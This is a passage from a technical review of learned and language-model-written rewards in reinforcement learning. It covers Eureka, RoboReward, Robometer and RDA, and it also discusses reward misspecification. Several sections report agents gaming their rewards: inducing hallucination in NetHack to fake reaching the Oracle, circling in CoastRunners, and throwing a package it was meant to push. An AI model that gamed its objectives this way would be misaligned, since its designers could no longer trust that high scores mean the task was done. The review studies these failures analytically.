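Rocamonde and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid using only CLIP's measure of similarity between an image and a text description as the reward. The humanoid learned to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position from one-sentence descriptions, but not to stand on one leg or cross its arms. Only the largest CLIP model they tried worked for kneeling, and the success rate rose sharply when they gave the simulated body more realistic textures and moved the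 camera. These poses have no built-in reward, so the experiment shows that similarity can work without a written reward, but not how the two compare.

RL-VLM-F (Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward network on a vision-language model's choices between pairs of images. On seven tasks, including Cartpole and folding cloth, it outperformed rewards based on similarity scores, and on most it performed nearly as well as learning from preferences computed from the built-in reward. RL-VLM-F's agents also trained on the learned reward alone. Müller and Kudenko kept the task reward in their tests and found that the same kind of learned reward generally worked better as a potential than when added directly.

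*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* summarises a comparison by Klissarov and colleagues (2025) in which reward models trained on AI preferences also did best, although they were still noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour. Similarity scores matched the true objectives poorly, and numerical scores requested directly from a language model missed the details of complex environments.

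In an earlier paper, *Motif* (2024), Klissarov and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of the short text messages NetHack displays, such as a notice that a door has opened. They trained a reward function on its preferences and reduced the reward for messages that kept repeating. An agent trained on this reward alone reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and adding the two rewards together worked better still.

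In one NetHack task, the agent had to find a character called the Oracle, and the task reward checked whether the Oracle's symbol appeared next to the agent. When trained on the task reward and the Motif reward together, the agent learned to kill and eat a yellow mould, which causes hallucinations. It then stood near another monster until the monster looked like the Oracle. This satisfied the task reward without reaching the Oracle. The shaping had made the agent capable enough to find this flaw in the task reward. Klissarov and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the combination of rewards, because neither led to it alone.

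### General-purpose reward models for robots

Most of the methods above learn a new reward for each task. Since 2025, several groups have each trained a single model that scores a robot's progress from video on any task described in words.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, fine-tuned vision-language models to score a whole episode from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete success). Existing robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so the researchers made failure examples from successful episodes. They kept a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot but changed the instruction to putting it on a shelf, or they cut the video off early.

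On 2,831 test episodes, the larger RoboReward model was off by 0.665 points on average, the lowest error among 22 models available around the end of 2025. Its error ranged from 0.10 on one robot dataset to 1.39 on another. GPT-5 mini came second at 0.691, but the labels may have favoured it because it helped plan and check the changed instructions, and the people who verified the test labels saw its reasons. On the part of the test where people had scored real robot attempts, GPT-5 mini's error was 0.862, slightly worse than the 0.847 of a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters and no reward training.

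Lee and colleagues then improved a real robot's policy with the score as its only reward. In 20 trials per task, the success rates were:

| Reward for training | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgement of success | 75% | 90% |

The advantage over the untrained policy is clear, but the gap with human judgement is less certain, because a difference as large as 15 successes to 10 would arise by chance about one time in five.

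*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) combines progress scores with preferences. For successful demonstrations, the model learns that progress rises evenly from 0 to 1. Failed attempts have no progress labels, so the model learns only to rank them below successful ones. The training data contain over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot.

Reward models were tested on 976 new recordings from three universities. The first measure below is the correlation between a model's score and the time elapsed in successful videos. The second is how well a model's final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

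| Model | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Robometer, trained on progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| RoboReward, smaller model | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| RoboReward, larger model | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| ReWiND, retrained on Robometer's data | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The test put some competing models at a disadvantage. Robo-Dopamine normally also receives an image of the goal, and RoboReward normally scores whole episodes, but this test required a score for every frame. Still, when Liang and colleagues trained their own model on RoboReward's data, it ranked attempts better than RoboReward did, reaching 0.55.

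On a real robot, Robometer raised the success rate on moving a bowl out of a dish rack from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, the success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward. In simulation, on two tasks that agents could eventually learn from the success signal alone, adding a small version of Robometer let them learn in a quarter to a half as many steps. *Large Reward Models* (2026) cites two newer models from July and August 2026, VLM-AR3L and Dream2Reward.

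For the question of learned against hand-designed rewards, these robot experiments offer little direct evidence:

| Method | Agent trained on | Comparison with a built-in or hand-designed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Brys and colleagues | Task reward plus potential | Task reward alone |
| FLORA | Task reward plus potential | Success signal alone |
| Christiano and colleagues | Learned reward alone | Built-in reward |
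| Rocamonde and colleagues, humanoid | Learned reward alone | None |
| RL-VLM-F | Learned reward alone | Preferences computed from the built-in reward |
| Motif | Learned reward, with and without the task reward | Game score |
| RoboReward, real robot | Learned reward alone | Human success labels |
| Robometer, real robot | Learned reward and learned success signal | None in online training |

Real robots rarely have a tuned dense reward to compare with, because computing distances requires the position of every object. Simulators provide these positions, so the newer papers could also have trained agents on Meta-World's dense rewards.

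### Is accuracy on held-out data enough?

Lee and colleagues treat accuracy on their benchmark as a meaningful proxy for usefulness in training. In three simulated tasks, a reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes correlated with the final success rate of agents trained on it (r = 0.83). The comparison used one model at different stages of its training, including before training began, so it mostly shows that a bad reward model produces bad agents, not that the better of two good models produces the better agent. In Liang and colleagues' test, for example, the smaller RoboReward model ranked attempts at least as well as the larger one, although its benchmark error was higher (0.845 against 0.665).

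The choice of accuracy measure also matters, because a reward can correlate closely with time in successful videos without distinguishing success from failure. A stopwatch would have a perfect correlation, but it would give a failure of the same length the same final score. The progress-only version of Robometer shows a milder form of this problem, with a correlation of 0.93 but a ranking score of 0.31. The problem also appeared when Xu and colleagues replaced FLORA's program with a neural network that used the same tracked points and training objective. The correlation with time rose from 0.97 to 0.99, but the rank correlation across good and bad attempts fell from 0.80 to 0.60. The network had only five successful demonstrations to constrain it, and no examples of failure.

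Even a measure that includes failures weights them by how often they occur in the test data, whereas a learning agent visits states according to how much reward they give. Suppose a model scores 995 of 1,000 test episodes correctly, but in the other five the gripper hovers just above the target and the model gives a 5 instead of a 4. Its average error is 0.005 points. But if hovering is easier than letting go at the right place, an agent trained on this model has no reason to learn the last step, and the error then occurs in every episode.

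Lee and colleagues found this error in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which gave the top score to a robot that was still holding the monkey above the towel. It also gave 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 to one that opened it. Its average benchmark error was 0.906, only about a quarter of a point higher than RoboReward's, but training with it raised success on the monkey task by 5 percentage points, compared with 45 for RoboReward.

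In Liang and colleagues' experiment, RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object. Because the score also determined when an episode ended, each such mistake rewarded the wrong behaviour and ended the attempt before the robot could complete the task correctly.

Collecting new labels during training helps with states that the original data didn't cover. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all comparisons at the start instead, the learned reward captured only part of the game. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. Even a reward model that predicted the early comparisons perfectly could have learned nothing from them about play at that level.

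FLORA can't collect new labels, so it depends on what its demonstrations cover. On a lever-pulling task, Xu and colleagues drew all five demonstrations from one-eighth of the possible positions. The rank correlation was still 0.89 under the original test conditions but dropped to 0.17 when they shifted the objects further. With five clumsy demonstrations, the rank correlation in the shifted positions was only 0.13, meaning that the reward barely separated good attempts from bad. The correlation with time was 1.00 in the same positions, so checking that measure alone would not have revealed the problem.

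Moving the camera has a similar effect on models that work from images. Turning the simulated camera by 30 degrees lowered ReWiND's rank correlation from 0.53 to 0.41 and FLORA's from 0.80 to 0.67. On the real box-opening task, Xu and colleagues moved the camera by nearly 45 degrees and trained a policy for 30 minutes with each of the old reward models. The robot then opened the box in 2 of 20 trials with ReWiND and 15 of 20 with FLORA. When the box was moved by 10 cm in each direction, the robot succeeded 0 times with ReWiND and 19 times with FLORA. Some problems, such as a weak grip, aren't visible from any camera position, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their model may miss such failures until the object slips.

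Random noise in the scores does less harm than these consistent errors. Suppose two outcomes deserve a 4 and a 5, and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. By Laud and DeJong's formula, six tries of each are enough to tell them apart with 95% confidence. If the model always gives both a 5, no number of tries is enough. The form of the score also affects how much harm an error does. In Lee and colleagues' simulated tasks, agents trained on learned progress scores did almost as well as those trained on the simulator's own success signal, but agents trained on a learned success signal did much worse. A success scored one progress level too low still earns partial credit, while a success labelled as a failure earns none.

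## Reward code written by language models

A language model can write the reward as a short program that reads positions, speeds and contacts directly from the simulator. This makes the program fast enough to run in thousands of parallel copies of a task, and a person can read and edit it. By contrast, a reward model that works from images has to process every frame, and its errors are hard to find by inspection. But the program needs an environment that provides those positions, speeds and contacts, so it can't be used when the only input is a camera image or an Atari screen.

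*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) made this approach well known. It cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal. The paper's method, also called Eureka, uses GPT-4 to automate the trial and error.

### How Eureka searches for a reward

1. A script extracts the parts of the environment's source code that define its state and actions, leaving out any existing reward. GPT-4 receives this code, a short description of the task and some general advice on writing rewards.
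2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions. Some crash, but in every environment tested, at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. PPO trains an agent on each working candidate.
4. Eureka compares the agents by their task score, such as the success rate, and keeps the reward that produced the best one.
5. It then writes a report on that reward, listing the value of each of its terms and the task score at several points in training.
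6. GPT-4 receives the best reward and the report, and writes 16 new versions. After five rounds, Eureka returns the best reward it has found.

The report helps GPT-4 identify which part of the reward to change, which a success rate of 30% doesn't show. If one term stays flat throughout training, GPT-4 can rescale or replace it.

Ma and colleagues print an example for turning an object in a robot hand. The first version added the distance between the nearest fingertip and the object to the reward, which pays the hand for staying away. A later version replaced this with exp(−10 × distance), which is largest on contact. The search also added a penalty for turning the object faster than 0.5:

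0.2 × exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5))

The penalty is 0.2 just above the limit but only 0.001 at a speed of 1.5, so it barely discourages the fast turning it seems meant to prevent. Eureka can keep such a term because it selects reward functions by how well the resulting agents perform, so the code doesn't have to make sense.

Eureka performs reward replacement inside a bi-level search. The agent trains only on the reward computed by the generated code, and Eureka uses the task score only to choose between candidates. Each candidate gets a full training run, so the search accounts for longer-term effects than LIRPG's gradient, which covers only one policy update, but it needs far more training.

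### What the 83% counts

Eureka reports that its rewards beat rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Nine of the tasks came with Isaac Gym and involve robots ranging from a four-legged walker to a quadcopter. The other 20 require two simulated hands to work together, for example to pass an object from one to the other.

In the more detailed results, Eureka matched or exceeded the human reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 hand tasks. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%, so the headline figure appears to include ties.

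The 52% is also hard to interpret. On the Isaac Gym tasks, the normalised score is

(generated − sparse) / |human − sparse|

where "sparse" is the score of an agent trained on the task metric itself. Suppose the sparse reward leads to a score of 4, the human reward to 5 and the generated reward to 7. The normalised score is 3. If the human reward had led to 6, it would be 1.5, although the generated reward did equally well. A few tasks on which the human reward barely helped can therefore raise the average a lot.

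The human baseline was a serious one in some respects. The researchers who designed the benchmark tasks wrote its dense rewards, and Eureka kept the PPO settings that had been tuned to make those rewards work well. GPT-4's training data also probably contained little about the tasks, since the benchmarks came out around or after the data's cutoff date. Later models, however, may have been trained on the published rewards.

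However, Eureka had many more attempts. One search tests up to 5 × 16 = 80 rewards, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for up to 400 training runs. They then trained five new agents on each final reward, so a single lucky run can't decide the result, but Eureka still benefits from choosing among up to 80 candidates by the same task score used in the comparison. Even if generated rewards were only as good as the human reward on average, the best of 80 would be about 2.4 standard deviations better, assuming normally distributed quality and no noise in the scores.

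The user does end up with a better reward. But the experiment compares a search by GPT-4 with a finished human reward, so it doesn't test whether GPT-4 understands the task better than an expert does. An expert with the same 80 training runs might also have found a better reward.

The scoring rule was also lenient towards unstable training. Each run's score came from the best of its ten checkpoints, so an agent that reached 90% success and then collapsed still scored 90%. The same rule applied to every method, but it hides a failure that a user would notice.

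*Text2Reward* (2023) describes a similar method and tests it mainly on robot manipulation tasks from ManiSkill2 and Meta-World. The language model receives a compact description of the environment instead of the source code, and people can comment on the trained agent's behaviour so that the model can revise the reward. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, agents trained with the generated code had success rates and learning speeds similar to or better than those of agents trained with expert-written rewards.

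Neither method restricts the code to the potential form. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) therefore warns that a bad program from either method can change the optimal policy. It recommends either asking the language model for a potential between 0 and 1 or explicitly justifying the use of a more general reward.

Eureka relies on its search to discard bad reward programs. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reports that, on the 20 hand tasks, training collapsed with 21.2% of Eureka's generated rewards, and the agent gamed another 10.4%. If a third of the candidates fail in one of these ways and the failures are independent, a round of 16 will almost certainly include at least one that avoids both. A collapse is easy to detect from the task score, but gaming is detectable this way only if the score drops.

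### Four attempts instead of 400

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* tests how well a language model writes rewards without a large search. Its main experiments use Claude Haiku 4.5 to write the reward and PPO to train the agent. Unlike Eureka, the method mostly produces shaping rewards, because the model is prompted to start from the task reward and add one-time bonuses of 0.1 to 0.3 for subgoals.

In the simpler condition, the model writes one reward and the agent trains on it. In the other, a short trial run tests the reward first. If the success rate is below 95%, the program gives the model the reward code, the training results, a list of common mistakes and an automatic diagnosis. The model can revise the reward up to three times, and then a new agent trains from scratch.

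The table gives means over ten seeds, except for revision on the two locomotion tasks, which used six. The first nine rows show success rates and the last two show returns.

| Task | No shaping | One generated reward | After revision | Hand-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
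| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Reacher | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| FetchReach | 6.5% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 8.0% |
| HalfCheetah | 1,864 | 2,190 | 2,215 | 2,287 |
| Hopper | 453 | 485 | 472 | 462 |

On two further MiniGrid tasks, BlockedUnlockPickup and MultiRoom-N6, every method stayed below 1%.

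The approach worked best on DoorKey-8×8, where the agent almost never succeeds without shaping and the task has clear intermediate steps that a bonus can reward. Even there, the hand-designed reward did at least as well. On FourRooms, every shaped reward, including the hand-designed one, did worse than no shaping. This may be because the agent only has to find a goal somewhere in four connected rooms, with no key or door to reward along the way. On LavaGap, the agent trained with the revised reward also scored 10 points below the unshaped agent.

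KeyCorridor is the only MiniGrid task on which revised rewards beat the hand-designed one by a wide margin, but the reported 86.7% success rate may be too high. The paper also reports five smaller reruns of the same method with its default settings, used as baselines for other tests, which had success rates of 71%, 55%, 53%, 40% and 35% with three or five seeds each. Their average, weighted by the number of seeds, is about 50%, which narrows the lead over the hand-designed reward (29.2%) from 57 points to about 21. Five runs in which the model received no text descriptions of events scored 86.8%, so either small changes in the setup can have large effects or the results are very noisy.

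### Three ways the generated rewards failed

The researchers read the generated programs and found two common faults and a rarer one.

The first failure is reward flooding, in which small rewards on many steps add up to more than the task reward. One program for DoorKey-8×8 gave the agent 0.02 for each step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time.

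MiniGrid's default limit for this task is 640 steps, or ten for each of its 8 × 8 cells. Moving forward on every step would therefore earn 0.02 × 640 = 12.8, compared with at most 1 for reaching the goal. An agent that walks in circles also has to turn. If it turns on one step in four, it collects

0.02 × 480 = 9.6

An agent that finishes in 25 steps earns a task reward of about 0.96 and at most 0.5 in forward bonuses, for a total below 1.5.

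PPO discounts later rewards, here with γ = 0.99, which makes the difference between circling and finishing much smaller. Circling is then worth about 1.5, and finishing in 25 steps, 16 of them forward, is worth about 1.0. Halving the bonus to 0.01 would have made finishing the better choice in this example, at 0.90 compared with 0.75 for circling. A person reading the code could easily miss such an error, since 0.02 and 0.01 both look small next to a reward of 1.

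Flooding can also result from rewarding a sensible subgoal. In another DoorKey-8×8 run, the first program gave the agent 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step it held the key before opening the door. An agent that kept the door closed for 620 steps would receive 6.2 from the last term. A penalty late in the episode would subtract about 2.6, leaving 3.6, while an agent that opened the door and finished would receive at most 1.25. The agent succeeded in 29% of its trial episodes.

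The revised program no longer gave a bonus for holding the key, and an agent trained on it reached 99%. The paper attributes the improvement partly to the new version's tracking of progress through the rooms, but the printed code only records how far right the agent has moved and never adds anything to the reward for it. The improvement must therefore come from the other changes: removing the holding bonus and the late penalty, raising the door bonus to 0.3, and penalizing the agent for standing still for more than 60 steps.

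The second common fault is misreading the interface. In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent left, 1 turns it right and 2 moves it forward. A program written as if 1 meant "move right" would reward the agent for turning on the spot. Other programs tried to read information that the environment doesn't provide.

Less often, the shaping reward is too weak to affect learning. This fault is the hardest to identify because the agent looks the same as one that fails for another reason.

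### Which part of the feedback helped?

The revised rewards came with more attempts, more training and more information than the single generated ones. The researchers tried to separate these effects on two tasks:

| What the language model receives or does | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Writes one reward | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revises it using training figures only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Also receives a fixed list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
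| Also receives an automatic diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Writes three separate rewards, and a trial run picks the best | 92.3% | 60.1% |

Asking the model to try again and giving it only the numbers didn't help on KeyCorridor. Adding the fixed list, which warns against rewards on every step and confusion about action numbers, raised success there by 59 points, the clearest effect of any single addition. The diagnosis added 10 and 16 points, but with ten seeds, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Much of the benefit may therefore come from advice that the model could have received before writing its first reward.

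Extra training explains little of the revision method's gain on DoorKey-8×8. When trained for the same total number of episodes as that method, the unshaped agent reached 4.7% and the agent with one generated reward reached 57.9%. On KeyCorridor, however, the agent with one generated reward improved from 31.2% to 54.8% with the extra episodes.

Choosing the best of three rewards works well for a simple reason. On DoorKey-8×8, a generated reward tends either to work or to fail completely. If each has a 58% chance of working, the chance that at least one of three does is

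1 − 0.42³ ≈ 93%

This almost exactly matches the observed 92.3%, without any diagnosis or rewriting. The 5-point gap to revision is well within chance.

Both methods assume that the reward is what limits the agent. To test this, the researchers trained agents on every combination of five generated rewards and five training seeds, and estimated how much of the variation in results came from each:

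| Task | Choice of reward | Training seed | Interaction and other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper | 7% | 30% | 63% |

Most of these estimates are very uncertain because there were 25 runs per task. The interval for the reward's share runs from 0% to 90% on KeyCorridor and from 66% to 100% on DoorKey-8×8, so the reward clearly matters most on DoorKey-8×8. A better reward probably can't help much on Hopper. Training the unshaped agent there for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000 raised its return from 453 to 882, far above any result with a generated reward.

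The automatic diagnosis did some harm on locomotion. It reported reward hacking whenever the average shaped reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. HalfCheetah and Hopper have no success signal, so their recorded success rate was always zero, while returns reached hundreds or thousands. The warning therefore appeared after every trial run, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. A replacement rule that checks whether the return rises or falls during the trial stopped the false alarms, but still didn't produce a reliable gain over a single generated reward.

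The rule can give false warnings on grid tasks too. Bonuses of 0.2 for a key and 0.3 for a door already add up to 0.5. An agent that regularly opens the door but finishes the task only one time in ten would trigger the warning, even though it is making the progress the designer wanted. In a test with only three seeds, switching the rule off raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%.

With an untuned weight of 0.1, the novelty bonus RND reduced success on DoorKey-5×5 from 99.8% to 13.2%, but with a weight of 0.01, the agent solved the task every time. On DoorKey-8×8, the best of the three weights tested reached only 0.9% success, so the generated rewards kept their advantage on the larger task after this limited tuning.

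### When the task score misses the point

A search that selects rewards by success rate can choose one that leads to success in an unintended way. In one task from *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), the task was for a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it, and push it to a target while keeping contact. The success signal depended only on where the package ended up, and with the reward that Eureka found, the humanoid threw the package to the target.

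The RDA method keeps Eureka's loop but changes the feedback. GPT-5 first splits the instruction into subtasks and writes rewards with a term for each. After training, GPT-5 scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 from videos of the agent and explains the score in writing. RDA keeps the reward with the best average score, and GPT-5 uses the explanations to revise the subtasks and the code.

In the package task, one early agent moved the box to the target by leaning its torso against it. A success rate would not have revealed this problem. GPT-5 noted the weak hand contact and changed the code to multiply the pushing reward by the smaller of the two hands' contact values. If one hand has a contact value of 0.8 and the other doesn't touch the box, the multiplier is 0 and the agent gets no reward for pushing. With an average, the multiplier would have been 0.4, and the agent could still have collected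 reward by pushing with one hand.

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka and with the benchmarks' own rewards. RDA and Eureka both used GPT-5 and had the same computing budget. They trained agents with SAC, using three seeds per task. GPT-4.1 rated how well each agent followed the instruction, based on videos, and they rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1.

| Reward | ManiSkill: success | ManiSkill: instruction rating | HumanoidBench: success | HumanoidBench: instruction rating |
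|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 90% | 0.95 | 42% | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 87% | 0.87 | 52% | 0.47 |
| Hand-designed dense | 74% | 0.68 | 5% | 0.16 |
| Success signal alone | 17% | 0.28 | 0% | 0.07 |

The values come from the paper's chart. Its text gives slightly better figures for the hand-designed rewards on HumanoidBench, 8% and 0.25, but by either set of figures they rarely led to success, so they are a weak baseline on those four tasks. Both searches also beat the hand-designed rewards on the 12 ManiSkill tasks, which are a better test because those rewards worked most of the time there.

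On HumanoidBench, each search did best on the kind of measure it used for selection. Eureka, which selects by success, had the higher success rate, while RDA, which selects by a language model's assessment of the videos, had the higher rating from another language model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 may miss some of the same problems, so RDA's advantage could be smaller with human raters. The thrown package is still a clear case in which the rating reflected something that the success signal did not.

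A further test, on the package task and on plugging in a charger, added the parts of the method to Eureka one at a time. Continuing from the best agent of the previous round raised average success from 50% to 55%. Adding the video review raised success to 83% and the instruction rating from 0.35 to 0.82. Adding subtasks raised success to 100%.

Even with good feedback, RDA needed several candidates per round to succeed reliably. On these two tasks, it succeeded 20% of the time with one candidate per round, 51% with two, 90% with four and 100% with eight. Each ManiSkill candidate trained for 50 million steps, so five rounds of four candidates take a billion steps, 20 times as many as training once on an existing reward. Each HumanoidBench candidate trained for 10 million steps, so five rounds of eight take 400 million, or 40 times as many.

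Some conflicts between reward terms also remained. In a basketball task, the humanoid had to catch a ball and throw it into the basket, but the reward for catching consistently discouraged it from trying to throw.

### Do newer models make fewer mistakes?

The updated version of *When LLM Reward Design Fails* adds a test with two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. This time, every model received a complete description of the interface and the list of common mistakes before writing its first reward. The revised reward started from the same program as the reward written in a single attempt. The test used ten seeds per combination.

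| Model | DoorKey-8×8: first reward | DoorKey-8×8: revised | KeyCorridor: first reward | KeyCorridor: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

The interface errors disappeared for all three models. No program that the agents trained on used an invalid action number or an undocumented field. Haiku had made such errors in the main experiments, so the improvement came from the better documentation and not from newer models. The automatic checks rejected 29 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's revisions before it produced valid ones.

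Valid code can still define a bad reward. On DoorKey-8×8, Haiku's average success rate of 79.2% and standard deviation of 41.8 points fit two complete failures and eight near-perfect runs. Opus 5's average and standard deviation fit one run with about 11% success and nine perfect runs. One failure in ten runs instead of two is no evidence of progress. Opus 5's 32-point lead over Haiku on KeyCorridor is more suggestive, but chance could still explain it.

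Revision also helped less when the first prompt was good. Success rose in five of the six combinations and fell for Haiku on KeyCorridor, but none of these changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The largest gain, 15.7 points for Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, came from improvements in four of the ten runs, while the other six stayed the same. Writing several rewards and choosing the best was again competitive with revision when both used the same number of model calls and training episodes.

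A stronger language model can't fix a fault in the score used to select its rewards. Eureka's humanoid threw the package even though GPT-5 had written the reward and had received the full instruction. The search kept whichever rewards scored well on success, and the numerical reports it sent back to GPT-5 didn't show how the package had reached the target.

*MLREF* (2026) tries to make better use of each attempt by keeping a pool of reward terms from earlier attempts, combining them with different weights, and returning to an earlier version when a revision fails. It reports results 25.2% better than previous language-model methods on locomotion and 6.6% better on manipulation. *Causal Reward World Models* learns from stored data on many tasks which quantities affect the reward, then has the language model write a reward program for a new task in a single pass using only those quantities.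 Avoiding a search could greatly reduce the work for each new task, but only when someone has already collected data on related ones.

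## Reward misspecification and reward hacking

Some faulty reward programs fail to help the agent learn, while others teach it the wrong behaviour, such as walking in circles or throwing a package it should have pushed. These two problems need different remedies.

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward an agent optimises, called the proxy reward, and what the designer wants. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while performance on the true objective stalls or falls, so a reward can be misspecified without any agent hacking it. With shaping, the mismatch can be between the shaped reward and the task reward, or between the task reward and the designer's goal.

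Published definitions differ. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a proxy misspecified if it fails to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks outcomes. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) says hacking occurs when the proxy greatly overestimates the true reward for some state and action. The second definition seems too broad because it includes harmless rewards. For example, if a shaping potential jumps by 10 at a doorway, the agent receives far more reward for going through than the task gives, but it loses that extra reward when it returns.

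### Telling hacking from a failure to learn

Hacking and failed learning can both leave the task score flat. Plotting the proxy return and the task score over the same training run helps to separate them:

| | Task score rises | Task score doesn't rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy return rises** | Training is working so far | Possible reward hacking |
| **Proxy return doesn't rise** | The proxy is a poor measure of progress | Slow learning, poor exploration or a stuck optimiser |

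A proxy reward that rises while the score stays flat doesn't prove reward hacking. A corridor agent that has learned to reach cell 6 collects shaping reward without yet scoring, and it may only need more training. To check whether the reward is at fault, the designer can also compare the proxy return for the agent's behaviour with that for the intended behaviour. By the earlier estimate for DoorKey, walking in circles earned 1.5 and finishing only 1.0, so the reward was at fault. In the bent corridor, staying put earned 0 and finishing earned 0.40, so the reward favoured the intended behaviour and the optimiser was stuck.

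If neither curve rises, the agent may be learning slowly, in which case longer training will help. An agent that has never reached the goal has an exploration problem. An agent that reaches it occasionally, but no more often as training continues, probably has an optimiser problem.

The proxy return can also fall while the score rises. An exploration bonus, for example, shrinks as the agent becomes familiar with its environment. If an algorithm keeps changing the reward function, the proxy return may rise only because the function now assigns higher values to the same behavior. Scoring saved policies with one fixed version of the reward function avoids this problem.

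### Hand-designed rewards that went wrong

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the race, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

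DeepMind (2020) describes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it wasn't potential-based. But by OpenAI's account, the points came from the game itself. If the game score counts as the task reward, that reward was itself flawed. Adding a potential-based reward wouldn't have corrected the flaw, and an outer loop that maximised the score would have encouraged the circling.

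In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. Agents learned nothing on the full task from the success reward alone, so the researchers added rewards for reaching and grasping. In one version, the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip it over. A point on the underside, for instance, rises when the brick turns over, even if the arm never lifts it.

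In another version, the arm kept holding the brick, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Whether this is reward hacking depends on how much reward each behavior earns. The final design gave 0.25 per step for a grasp and 1 for a stack. Holding the brick for all 150 steps of an episode would then earn 37.5, while agents that stacked reliably earned over 100. An agent that kept holding the brick under these values would be stuck in a local optimum rather than hacking the reward.

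Popov and colleagues also found a way to avoid shaping. When they started episodes at points along successful trajectories, all their agents learned the task from the success reward within a million steps. This method requires a demonstrator or trained controller that can already do the task.

Driving has no built-in score, so researchers have to write the whole reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers and found clear signs of shaping in 13, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane. Of the ten papers it studied in detail, eight used shaping, but none of the eight described which part of the reward was shaping or discussed whether it preserved the optimal policy.

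"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" examines ten published reward functions. One of its checks compares the return of a car that stays parked with that of a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. The returns could be calculated for nine of the ten functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

Another check finds the crash rate at which a reward makes driving and staying parked equally good. If a completed 10 km trip returns 100, staying parked returns 0 and a crash halfway returns −400, this break-even rate is one crash per four completed trips, or one every 45 km. For all nine rewards, the break-even rate was at least 2,000 times the researchers' rough estimate of the crash rate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

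Although these rewards were misspecified, Knox and colleagues found no blatant reward hacking in the driving papers. They suggest that trial and error had removed it, since all eight teams that described their design process adjusted the reward until the agent drove acceptably. This process can remove only the faults that agents find during testing, and a better optimiser may find more.

### More capable agents can do worse

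*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine faulty proxy rewards in four environments: a traffic simulator, a simulated COVID epidemic, the Atari game Riverraid and a simulator of blood glucose in diabetes. The proxies had three kinds of fault. A misweighted proxy includes the right goals but gives them the wrong importance. A proxy with an ontological fault measures a goal by a different quantity, and one with a scope fault measures the goal over too small an area or too short a time.

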